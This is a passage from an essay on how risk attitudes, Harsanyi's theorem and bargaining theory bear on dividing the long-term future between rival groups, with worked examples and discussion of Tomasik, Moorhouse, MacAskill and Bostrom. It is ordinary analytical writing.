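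### Harsanyi's theorem

Expected utility theory removes the conflict, but it also leaves the planner very little freedom. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was the first to prove this. His theorem has three premises:

- What is better for each individual under risk follows expected utility theory.
- What is better for society under risk also follows expected utility theory.
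- Ex ante Pareto holds, including the rule that two prospects are equally good if they are equally good for everyone.

It follows that the social value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than coin-flips. Let V(a, b) be the social value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, each on its own scale from 0 to 1, with V(0, 0) = 0.

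Compare two coin-flips. One leads to (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other leads to (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Under both, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. The coin-flips are therefore equally good for each of them, and by ex ante Pareto they are equally good for society. Because society follows expected utility theory,

½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

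which means that V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

The remaining step is to find V(a, 0). By the definition of Ann's utility scale, getting utility a for certain is exactly as good for her as a gamble that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Bob gets 0 either way, ex ante Pareto implies that the two are equally good for society too, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1). Social value is then a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1), a weighted sum.

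A society that satisfies the premises can't be more risk-averse than its members. Suppose a hundred billion people will exist whatever happens. They can all have good lives for certain, or they can take a gamble with a 60% chance that all their lives are twice as good and a 40% chance that they all have zero welfare. If they are risk-neutral about their own welfare, they all prefer the gamble, because its expected welfare is 1.2 times that of the certain option. Now suppose a planner values total welfare x at x/(1 + x), where the certain option gives x = 1. She rejects the gamble because its expected value is 0.4, while the certain option's value is 0.5. A low ceiling on the value of total welfare can therefore lead her to overrule everybody. Someone who wants a ceiling could avoid this by applying it only to the value added by extra people, and letting value rise in proportion to welfare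 for any fixed population.

Society can still be cautious if its members are. The theorem is about utility and leaves open how utility relates to well-being, an objection the economist Amartya Sen raised against Harsanyi. If each person's utility is the square root of her well-being, the sum of utilities gives priority to the worse off, as in the earlier example where Ann and Bob's welfare was the square root of their resources. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk put it, the theorem links the correct attitude toward inequality with the correct attitude toward risk. Ordinary utilitarianism follows only if we also assume that people should be risk-neutral about their own well-being, which seems implausible at first.

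They suggest an indirect argument for risk neutrality. If it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being, the theorem requires everyone to have the same utility function, and so the same attitude to risk. Neutrality is then the natural choice because of its symmetry. But someone who agrees with Buchak that reasonable people differ about risk could just as well treat this requirement as evidence against the premises.

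### Diamond's objection

The best-known objection to the theorem targets the idea that society should follow expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond raised it in 1967, and *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) illustrates it with a single donated kidney. Two patients need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Most people think tossing a coin is better than simply giving the kidney to one of them. But under expected utility theory, if the two outcomes are equally good, tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to either patient outright.

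A common reply, from the philosopher John Broome, is that the coin-flip changes the outcomes. Losing after a fair chance differs from never having had a chance, and a complete description of the outcome should include that difference. This makes the preference for the coin-flip formally consistent with the theorem. The drawback, as with the earlier redescription of Buchak's gambles, is that an outcome now includes the lottery that produced it. Bradley and Stefánsson add that someone still has to say exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and show that no contradictions result.

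Others accept Diamond's point and give up expected utility theory for society. Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, says the theorem forces anyone who wants to favour equality to choose between social rationality and the Pareto principle. Those who keep Pareto try to equalise people's prospects instead of their outcomes, which can lead them to choose an option that turns out worse in every state. In Nebel's example, one option gives Cat and Dan 32 and 28 on heads, and 60 and 32 on tails. The other gives them 24 and 32 on heads, and 56 and 32 on tails. The first option is better however the coin lands, because the better-off person gets 32 under both options on heads but the worse-off person gets 28 instead of 24, and on tails Cat gets more and Dan gets the same. But with the squared risk function, Cat's and Dan's prospects are worth 39 and 29 under the first option, and 32 each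 under the second. Someone who gives the worse prospect three quarters of the weight scores the options at 31.5 and 32, and chooses the second. If she could find out how the coin would land by looking at a napkin, she would have to avoid looking, because she would then choose the first option whatever she saw.

It might seem that people's own attitudes to risk could explain why the lottery is better. Bradley and Stefánsson show that on Buchak's theory they tend to do the reverse. With the squared risk function, half a chance of a kidney is worth only a quarter of a kidney to each patient. The lottery therefore creates half as much value, added person by person, as giving the kidney to one patient outright. The same thing happens to Ann and Bob. Giving Ann the whole 100 outright scores 100, compared with 60 for the certain division and 50 for the coin-flip. A planner who simply added up their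 cautious valuations would give everything to Ann. If ex ante Pareto holds and both people have the same attitude to risk, the lottery is better than an outright gift only if society dislikes inequality more than they dislike risk. (Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a different theory, in which chances are themselves goods that people can value.)

Diamond's objection is a good reason to doubt that society must always follow expected utility theory. It is a much weaker reason for caution about a gamble that everyone wins or loses together, because nobody in such a gamble has a better chance than anyone else. Fairness therefore can't explain why a planner should refuse such a gamble when everyone in it wants to accept.

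### Respecting people's caution

Buchak's principle, which covers choices for a single person, is to assume caution when that person's attitude to risk is unknown. Mogensen argues that the reasons for this principle favour considering each person separately when a choice affects a group.

Buchak argues that we should take only risks that nobody could reasonably reject. In the ticket example, Afryea and Beom-seok would both reject E in favour of F, so a planner who chose E could not justify it to either of them. Mogensen compares choosing E to paternalism, because the planner acts for their sake but ignores their own reasonable view of how to pursue their welfare.

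Pettigrew adds up welfare first and then applies his combined risk function to the total, so he would take the coin-flip that Ann and Bob both dislike. He can't easily reverse the order, because his argument is aimed at total utilitarians, who hold that only the goodness of outcomes matters. F's outcome is no better than E's whichever ticket comes up, so a planner who insists on F must care about something besides outcomes.

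In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replied to a draft of Mogensen's paper. He begins his defence with a case in which two people disagree about a probability. Suppose a planner can produce 2 units of welfare for certain, or 5 if the FTSE 100 share index rises and none if it doesn't. Asa thinks the chance of a rise is 50%, which gives the gamble an expected total of 2.5. Bea thinks it is 25%, which gives 1.25. They have the same evidence and, Pettigrew assumes, are both rational. Utilitarianism doesn't determine which probability the planner should use, so she might look for one she can justify to both. He thinks attitudes to risk work the same way. On his view, the planner must justify her risk function to the people affected, but she may then apply it to total welfare, even if all of them would have chosen differently for themselves.

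The comparison shows that a utilitarian who allows several reasonable attitudes to risk needs some way to pick one. Mogensen answers that if several are equally reasonable, a consequentialist should conclude that any of them will do. A duty to use other people's attitudes must come from something other than consequentialism, such as respect. He also doubts that the planner's defence would satisfy Afryea and Beom-seok. The planner could tell them that E was a best choice by the risk function they share, but E would have been a best choice by any other risk function too. If respect gives people a say over the risk function, it is hard to see why it should stop mattering when they all object to the result.

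### People who may never exist

Working person by person requires a value for each person's prospect, but most future people's prospects don't have one. If someone will be born on heads and never exist on tails, she has no level of welfare on tails, so Buchak's formula can't give her prospect a value. The sum of the values of everyone's prospects is then undefined. Many choices affect who is born, as the earlier examples about children showed, and the choices at issue here could lead to extinction.

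Working outcome by outcome avoids this problem, since the planner adds up the welfare of whoever exists in each outcome. This method is safe for a risk-neutral planner, because if the population is fixed, shares her probabilities and is also risk-neutral, it never goes against what everyone would want for themselves. A cautious planner who uses it gives up the respect for people's own preferences that was supposed to justify her caution.

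Mogensen considers three possible solutions. In one, the planner respects the risk attitudes only of people who are certain to exist, and treats effects on everyone else as a more impersonal part of morality. He finds this reasonable, but it makes people's attitudes to risk almost irrelevant to choices about the long-term future.

She could instead count non-existence as a welfare level of zero. Mogensen finds this incredible, because people who don't exist have no welfare, just as they have no height or weight. The zero also gives strange results in Buchak's formula. Suppose a possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of existing. If she exists, her life will be worth 1, except for a one-in-100,000 chance that it is worth −1. With the squared risk function, the chance of a good life adds about 10⁻¹² to her score and the chance of a bad one subtracts about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Her prospect therefore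 ranks below never existing, although any life she had would almost certainly be good. If everyone's prospects were like hers, the planner would prefer an empty future to one with 99,999 good lives for every bad one. The chance that any particular person will exist in the distant future is far below one in a million, so even a much smaller risk of misery would lead the planner to prefer an empty future.

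The third option is to assess people's prospects on the assumption that they exist. For each possible population, the planner works out each member's prospect given that this population exists, and adds up the results. She then applies Buchak's formula to these totals. Mogensen rejects this rule because of an example from Timothy Luke Williamson, which has three equally likely states. A dash means that the person doesn't exist.

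| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option G: Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Option G: Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Option G: Csaba | 0 | 0 | – |
| Option H: Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Option H: Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Option H: Csaba | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Option H differs from G only in that Csaba also exists in state 3, with a life worth living. Under G, each state has a different population, so the rule uses the totals 4, 10 and 10, and with the squared risk function G scores 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the rule first requires valuing each person's prospect across those two states. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba's prospect is worth 0.25. Their total of 5.25, combined with the 4 from state 1, gives H a score of 4.56. Adding one good life therefore lowers the score sharply, from 6.67 to 4.56, whereas an outcome-by-outcome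 calculation would raise it slightly, to 6.78.

Expected utility theory doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same answer however one groups the states. Buchak's theory requires a planner to apply the formula to final outcomes, but this rule applies it twice. The example refutes only one rule, and Mogensen claims only that he knows of no acceptable alternative.

For the cosmic choice, the problem of existence matters more than the order of adding up. When a fixed group of people share a risk function and all win or lose equally, total welfare is each person's welfare multiplied by the number of people, so both orders give the same ranking. Pettigrew's extreme futures have this equality, since everyone flourishes in the happy one and everyone suffers in the miserable one. If the same cautious people were going to live in one or the other, a planner could follow their shared preference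 in either order. But the two futures would contain different people, and none of them will exist if humanity dies out soon.

A duty of caution remains only towards people who will exist whatever we choose. This duty can matter a great deal for policies that affect people already alive. Respect for the risk attitudes of most people in the distant future favours neither caution nor boldness. A planner may still be cautious about the long-term future because of her own attitude to risk, or because she thinks it especially wrong to cause misery, but she would need to defend those reasons separately.

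## Two rival groups: divide the future or compete for all of it

Rival groups usually have no planner to choose for all of them. Each group must then decide whether to settle for a sure share of the universe or fight for a chance at all of it. If a group sees no value in what its rival would do with the galaxies, it would consider losing that fight as bad as the universe being empty.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines such a contest between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The ecologists want to preserve natural ecosystems, including the suffering of the animals in them. The welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitat disappears. Both are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (an AI system that can do roughly whatever people can), and the winner will impose its values on the whole reachable universe.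 Each group values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so at even odds the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

The two groups could make a deal instead. The welfarists would get rid of 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulated wildlife that doesn't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as winning. Each group would then get about 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

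### Where the extra value comes from

Part of the gain comes from the two groups wanting different things from the same resources. The ecologists care most about variety and about large, majestic animals, while the welfarists may care most about insects, because there are so many of them. As an invented example, large animals might account for 80 of the ecologists' 100 points and insects for 20, with the reverse for the welfarists. If the ecologists then decide what happens to the large animals and the welfarists decide what happens to the insects, each group gets 80 points. This works even if neither group minds risk and both care as much about the last insect as the first.

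The rest of the gain comes from diminishing value. A group with partial control can deal with its most important concerns first, so the first half of the universe is worth more to it than the second, even if all the resources are identical. If two groups have square-root value, each gets 71% of the value of all the galaxies by taking half of them, compared with an expected 50% from a fight that each is equally likely to win.

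Tomasik separates these two sources of gain when he compares compromise to a market. In his risk-neutral example, one group wants to fill the universe with flourishing lives and the other wants as many paperclips as possible. A risk-neutral group with a 30% chance of winning everything is in the same position as one that owns 30% of everything. It can still gain by swapping, because the paperclip makers need planets with iron and carbon for steel, while the other group needs stars to power its simulations. Risk-averse groups can make the same swaps, and they also gain from certainty, as people do when they buy insurance. Tomasik notes in a footnote that compromise brings no gain if both groups are risk-neutral and want incompatible things from identical resources. For example, a paperclip maker with a two-thirds chance of beating a staple maker is indifferent between fighting and taking two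 thirds of the metal.

A graph shows how much room there is for a deal. Put the welfarists' value W on one axis and the ecologists' value E on the other. The expected results of fighting, at every possible odds, lie on a straight line between total victory for one group and total victory for the other. The best available deals form a frontier between the same two points. If the groups' values aren't exact opposites, Tomasik expects this frontier to be concave, so that it bulges above the line and offers both groups something better than a fight. He illustrates it with the formula

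E = 100 − W²/100

At even odds, each group needs at least 50, so deals on this frontier can give the welfarists from 50 to 71 and the ecologists from 75 down to 50. Tomasik's curve also describes a division of identical galaxies in which the welfarists value their share x at 100√x and the ecologists value the rest at 100(1 − x).

### The least a group will accept

A group that would win everything with probability p, and otherwise get nothing, should accept any share s for which v(s) is greater than p. On the linear view, the threshold for s is p. With square-root value, or with linear value and Buchak's squared risk function, the threshold is p², as it was for a single chooser. The same rule applies if one party is an AI system, or if the parties are competing moral views in one undecided mind.

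| Value of a share x | Minimum at a 20% chance of winning | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| √x | 4% | 25% | 64% |
| x² | 45% | 71% | 89% |

Both groups can gain from a deal if their minimum shares add up to less than the whole. For two linear groups that agree on the odds, the minimums always add up to exactly the whole, so there is nothing to gain. Two square-root groups need only p² + (1 − p)² between them. At even odds this is half the universe, which leaves the other half to divide however they like.

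When a linear group and a square-root group have even odds of winning everything, the linear group needs at least half to accept a split, and the square-root group needs at least a quarter. Any split that gives the linear group between half and three quarters therefore benefits both. If the linear group gets 60%, it values that share at 0.60, and the square-root group values its 40% at 0.63, while each would expect only 0.50 from competing. Tomasik remarks that compromise becomes much more attractive even if only one side is risk-averse, which is why people can buy insurance from companies that hardly mind the risk.

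The rule allows a range of acceptable deals. One way to choose among them is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two groups' gains over fighting. In the mixed case, it gives 63% of the galaxies to the linear group and 37% to the cautious one. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, Tomasik calculates that the solution gives the welfarists a utility of about 34 and the ecologists about 88, compared with 20 and 80 from fighting. If we read his curve as a division of galaxies, the welfarists get only about a ninth of them, although fighting would give them a one-in-five chance of winning them all. They are still better off with the deal, and the ecologists get the difference as a sort of insurance premium.

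Tomasik admits that bargains like this reward power, and he sees no way to avoid it. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) ignores power and defines a compromise between two opposed parties as the policy that maximises the lower of their two rescaled utilities. On Tomasik's curve and scale, this policy would give each group a utility of about 62. Both groups would accept that if their odds of winning were even, but ecologists with an 80% chance of winning would rather fight.

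### Early deals and insurance

The gain from a settlement can be far larger than in Tomasik's case if losing is nearly a disaster. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of an overwhelming lead in AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would control 1. Each country values resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. Each would accept as little as 100 guaranteed units instead of competing. Giving both countries this minimum, which is 1% of the total, leaves 98% to bargain over. Both would accept an even split as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning.

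These figures depend heavily on what the loser keeps. With logarithmic value and even odds, the least each side would accept is the square root of the winner's share times the loser's share. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, each side would insist on 1,000. It is also unclear whether great powers care only about orders of magnitude, though most people would probably think keeping half is much better than a coin flip for everything.

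Uncertainty about who will win makes these deals possible. In Moorhouse's model, the surplus is 98% of the resources at even odds, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 9% when it has a 99% chance. The surplus is a concave function of a side's chance of winning, and neither side can predict which way its estimate of that chance will move, so the expected surplus shrinks as they learn more. The stronger side might want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it enough of the surplus to settle now. Moorhouse concludes that in principle rivals should settle early. He also worries that they might sign away enormous resources before they understand their own values, and he suggests limits on how much anyone can commit and ways to cancel badly judged deals.

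Groups that aren't fighting can also trade risk. In another of Moorhouse's examples, a risk-neutral owner and a cautious one with logarithmic value each expect to have 100 units if the economy turns out large and 10 if it turns out small, with equal probability. The cautious owner agrees to give the other 30 units if the economy is large, in return for 8 if it is small. The risk-neutral owner's expected holding rises from 55 units to 66. The cautious owner now has 70 or 18, which she values as much as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6.

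At a cosmic scale, the risk might be that aliens have already settled a distant region. Suppose a cautious group owns only ten galaxies, all in that region, and has an even chance of being able to use all ten or none. If the value it places on galaxies grows with the square root of their number, it would trade all ten for anything above two and a half safe galaxies near Earth, while a linear group would offer up to five. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that groups with diminishing value will give up most of their resources in such trades. Each trade would be voluntary and make both sides better off by their own standards, but linear groups could end up owning most of the universe.

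### Why rivals may still fight

Tomasik notes that some groups value each additional unit of resources more than the last and would prefer to gamble. His example is a group that wants to build one huge happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. The group would therefore rather have an even chance of getting all the available matter than a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such groups are rare.

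They will sometimes settle, however. At even odds, a group that values a share x at x² insists on at least 71% of the universe, and a square-root group will accept 25%. These add up to 96%, so a deal is just possible. No division would ever satisfy both the x² group and a linear group, but the two could agree to toss a coin for the universe, which would give them the same gamble without the damage of a war.

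Groups that overestimate long shots can behave similarly. *Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) presents a model in which risk-seeking sides are less likely than risk-averse ones to keep the peace if resources are unequal enough. A weak group overvalues its small chance of a large prize, so it attacks even though attacking leaves it worse off on average. The theorem is about idealised players, and applying it to armed groups in the Sahel is an interpretation.

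Disagreement about the odds is probably a more common obstacle. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting, on terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. By the same logic, two evenly matched bull seals should divide a harem of 100 cows instead of risking injury. But if two linear groups each think they have a 60% chance of winning, they will demand 120% of the universe between them. Square-root groups can be more overconfident and still reach a deal. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, they will demand only 98% between them. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Tomasik hopes that very rational agents would resolve disagreements about facts, but he grants that even some people who think carefully about evidence deny that they have to resolve them.

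Rivals can sometimes reach a deal more easily when each is confident in its own values. In an online comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Moorhouse's summary of his paper, OscarD suggests that the United States and China could jointly build one AI system and let it reflect on what is good. Each presumably believes that honest reflection would support its own values, so each would expect to get more than half of what it wants. He also worries that two powers that divided the universe and remained rivals might later threaten each other or go to war. Building a joint AI would require each side to accept the system's conclusions even if they went against its own values.

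Enforcement is harder still, because a side that can take everything has little reason to honour an earlier promise to share. A cautious group can accept some risk of betrayal. If competing would give it an even chance of winning everything, a square-root group that has been promised half should accept if it thinks it has at least a 71% chance of receiving that half, even if betrayal would leave it with nothing. A linear group with the same offer would need to be certain of receiving its half.

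Moorhouse suggests that rivals could grow at the same pace, with each watching the other and retaliating against small violations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their arms control treaties. This fails if one side can secretly build something decisive. The rivals could also jointly create an enforcer controlled by AI systems that both had inspected. He is "more hopeful than not" that some such arrangement would work, but decision-makers may, he says, find the most promising methods too strange to trust.

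Distance makes an agreement harder to enforce. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. Delegates' messages from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and decisions would take as long to get back, so a trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds of negotiation. Settlers in a distant galaxy could break the agreement and destroy the inspectors. He therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first spacecraft leave. The groups could assign each other regions, or they could load every craft with the same agreed mixture of projects. Either plan depends on the settlers' goals staying fixed for billions of years, and Tomasik doubts that anyone could guarantee this.

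Some groups also hold values they regard as sacred, such as their claim to a holy place. Tomasik reports that offering money for these values seems to make people less willing to compromise, although they may trade one sacred value for another. A large share of the galaxies might therefore be the wrong thing to offer such groups.

### Trade as a route to a great future

The question so far has been whether a settlement is good for the groups that make it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, asks whether settlements could also make the future great by the standards of the correct moral view, whatever that is. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. The most direct way to reach one would be for nearly everyone to discover the correct view and act on it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. If there are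 moral truths, they may be strange enough that people don't want to follow them. If there aren't, people who start with different moral views have little reason to end up agreeing on details such as which kinds of experience are best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a more likely route is for a minority, perhaps as small as one in a million, to discover the correct view and trade with everyone else. If most people wanted only a pleasant society in the Milky Way and a few wanted as much happiness as possible anywhere, the few could have all the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also trade because they prefer different kinds of star system, are more or less patient, or have different attitudes to a risk that nobody can remove. Some could share resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might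 together build a society that is both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make such deals easier to find and enforce.

In his summary of the essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill names three big challenges for this route. One is that groups may come to value further resources linearly once they have satisfied their other wants. For example, people might collect galaxies as they do stamps. He notes that billionaires give away only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class does.

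The timing of a deal therefore matters. Suppose a group gets half of its total value from the first 1% of the universe and the other half, at a steady rate, from the remaining 99%. If it is competing for everything at even odds, it will settle for 1%. But if it already has that 1% and is competing only for the rest, it will insist on half of what remains, bringing its total to 50.5%. A linear group would do much better to bargain with it before it has secured the first 1%.

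Linear groups can still share resources in ways that suit both, but Forethought calculates that this can at most double the value each of two equal groups gets. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by a hundred different standards at once. Larger gains are possible if many people share a minor goal. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy, and each values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, which they all value. If they all build the civilisations, each gives up one galaxy of what she likes best and gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to her, which is a thousandfold gain.

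This doesn't help two rival groups much. With only two parties, each would have to value the shared goal at least half as much as its own private one. In a large population, every owner would also prefer to let the others contribute, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can prevent this. It prefers a government that can tax people who have power of their own, but that assumes the rivals have already settled who governs.

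Another challenge is that one group could try to extract resources from another by threatening to do things the other regards as terrible, such as mistreating huge numbers of animals. Under the rule for minimum shares, a linear group with an even chance of winning would normally insist on half. But if its rival could credibly threaten to respond to a refusal to settle by winning and then creating something as bad as the group's own victory would be good, refusing would have an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the group's minimum share would fall from half to nothing.

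Tomasik's market has a related weakness. He suggests that groups opposed to suffering could give up stars and planets to persuade others to use computer programs that don't suffer. Once people know that such trades are available, some may plan to cause suffering in order to be given stars and planets for stopping.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. Threats that are carried out could be worse. If a given amount of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good, using 1% of the universe to carry out threats would cancel the value of everything else. On the bounded view that scores good and bad separately, a single star system full of suffering could prevent a great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that without such threats, trade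 could bring about a mostly great future on every kind of view they consider except the linear ones. They admit they haven't studied the problem closely, and say little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

The remaining challenge is that something may prevent the trades. If a handful of people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will have the correct moral view. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, as most rich countries do with drugs that some people would say produce the best experiences money can buy.

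MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value. He had previously put the figure below 1%, and says that the possibility of trade between people with different values is a good reason to be more optimistic. But his estimate excludes futures with enormous suffering, which threats could bring about.

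## Many interests that need only a little

Most people and causes with a stake in the long-term future have no realistic chance of controlling it, so they have little to bargain with. But whoever does control it could satisfy some of them with a tiny share of the available resources. A comfortable income for everyone alive, a few protected rainforests and the upkeep of every religion's holy places would take a negligible part of 20 billion galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues call such interests resource-satiable, because a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost fully. They argue that everyone should give sharing more weight in planning for superintelligent machines than they give it today.

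### Insurance before anyone has won

Their first argument is that nobody knows when or where advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, so most people can gain by agreeing now that whoever gets rich from it will share. Extra money matters less to most people the richer they are, so the agreement would protect them much as fire insurance protects homeowners. Private investors can't easily buy this protection. Secretive start-ups don't sell shares to the public, a country that depends on one industry can't quickly move into another, and by the time a new technology is obviously valuable, its price has already risen.

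Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to power with a choice between certain control over one's own life and a 10% chance of control over ten lives. Someone who values control in proportion to the square root of the number of lives would want at least a 32% chance of controlling the ten. The example probably exaggerates how quickly power loses value, because only one of the ten lives is the chooser's own.

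Suppose ten people face this choice together and exactly one would win the gamble. All ten prefer the guarantee, so ex ante Pareto favours it. Ann and Bob's caution reduced the total welfare they had to share, but these ten people divide control over the same ten lives either way. The insurance argument therefore works whether they value each extra bit of power less or simply dislike the risk.

How equally people would agree to share depends on how they expect AI to affect their fortunes. If it works like a lottery in which the rich hold more tickets, the rich will agree to pool the winnings only if they get a larger share. If it makes people swap places at random, everyone has the same prospects, so all risk-averse people would accept equal shares. Someone with no chance of gaining has nothing to trade, but Bostrom and colleagues include her on grounds of fairness. A girl in an Azerbaijani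 village who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk that it destroys humanity, so she should get a share of the benefits if it doesn't.

### Nothing and almost nothing

Sharing also takes a smaller fraction of output as the economy grows. Bostrom and colleagues imagine guaranteeing everyone $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would cost about $304 trillion a year, nearly four times what the world produced in 2017. For 5% of output to cover it, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, depending on whether one adjusts for differences in local prices. That is about six doublings, which would take about two centuries at the past century's pace, with output per person doubling roughly every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that output could double every year or even every month once computers can run copies of human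 minds.

Growth also changes what to look for in a ruler. Suppose an interest needs 5% of today's output to be fully satisfied, and a smaller share satisfies it proportionally. One ruler is certain to give it 0.1% of output. Another has a 10% chance of giving it 10% and a 90% chance of giving it nothing, so her average gift is ten times as large. Today the first ruler would leave the interest 2% satisfied, while the second would leave it 10% satisfied on average. In an economy 75 times larger, the same interest needs only about 0.07% of output. The first ruler would then satisfy it fully, while the second would still have only a 10% chance of doing so.

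Bostrom and colleagues call the first ruler's attitude epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity. When resources are vast, making sure an interest gets some concern matters more than raising the average level of concern. If a state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, it would matter enormously that it gave something, but it might hardly matter whether it gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%.

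They defend this goal on several grounds. Many people alive today would prefer such a future, especially those whose modest aims lose out because resources are scarce. A ruler who thought a neglected interest might matter morally could satisfy it with very few resources, and using a moral parliament, one proposed method for deciding under moral uncertainty, might lead her to do so. Anyone who feels obliged to be generous, or at least not to be "a complete jerk", also has a reason to pursue this goal.

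Bostrom told Big Think, in an interview about his book *Deep Utopia*, that generosity generally becomes easier when one is doing well. Generosity still isn't certain. If a single ruler has a 10% chance of caring about a particular interest, there is a 90% chance that it gets nothing. If fifty rulers with equal resources each have an independent 10% chance of caring, the chance that none of them does is only about 0.5%, and any one of them would easily have enough resources to satisfy it. Spreading power is therefore one way to make epsilon-magnanimity likely, though fifty rulers from the same culture might all neglect the same things.

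### What a thousand small claims cost

Suppose a thousand interests each need a millionth of all resources. By Ord's count, a millionth of the reachable universe is 20,000 galaxies, which is a generous share. Together the thousand need 0.1%, so a competitor with the linear view who gets everything else still achieves 99.9% of what it wanted. If that competitor has an even chance of winning everything, promising them the 0.1% is worthwhile as long as their support raises its chance of winning to just over 50.05%.

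The number of claims matters as much as their size. A million claims of this size would use up the universe. Even giving eight billion people one galaxy each would take 40% of it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe an even smaller concession. They imagine digital minds, called super-beneficiaries, that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. For a total utilitarian, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom guess that from an ordinary human point of view it may be at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything. If each side sees no value in the other getting everything, humans should prefer the compromise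 unless they have more than a 90% chance of keeping everything. The utilitarian should prefer it unless super-beneficiaries have more than a 99.99% chance of getting everything.

### When the total levels off

Even if each of many interests is satiable, their combined value may or may not be. Suppose interest i can contribute at most mᵢ in value and needs resources rᵢ to reach 99% of that maximum. The total value cannot exceed the sum of the mᵢ, and resources equal to the sum of the rᵢ are enough to reach 99% of that limit. With a fixed number of interests, both sums are finite, so total value levels off. Even an endless list of interests has a finite total value if their maximum contributions shrink fast enough, as in ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which adds to 1.

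But more resources can also support more beings. Suppose a person with one unit of resources has a life barely worth living, and the value of a life with x units is 1 − 1/x. Each life can then be worth at most 1, and everyone is risk-averse about their own resources. If a planner divides ω units equally among a population fixed at 1,000, the total value is 1,000 × (1 − 1,000/ω), which never reaches 1,000.

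If the planner can also choose the population n, each person gets x = ω/n, so n = ω/x and the total value is

n(1 − 1/x) = ω(1/x − 1/x²)

The part in brackets is largest when x = 2, however large ω is. The best plan therefore gives everyone two units and uses any extra resources to add people. Each life is worth ½ and the total value is ω/4, which is linear in resources.

| Resources | Value with 1,000 people | Best population | Value with the best population |
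|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, prove a more general result about theories that add up how far each person's welfare exceeds some fixed level. On these theories, multiplying the resources by any number multiplies the best population size by the same number and leaves each person's consumption unchanged. This holds even if the theory first applies a concave function to everyone's welfare to favour the worse off. Total value is therefore linear in resources, although each person's welfare isn't. Average utilitarianism, by contrast, recommends a population of one however large the resources are, so on that view value levels off when that person's welfare does.

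A population can also grow more slowly than resources. If it grows only with the square root of resources, and nobody's life can be worth more than 1, total value eventually grows with the square root too. Total value then has no upper limit, but each additional unit of resources adds less than the one before.

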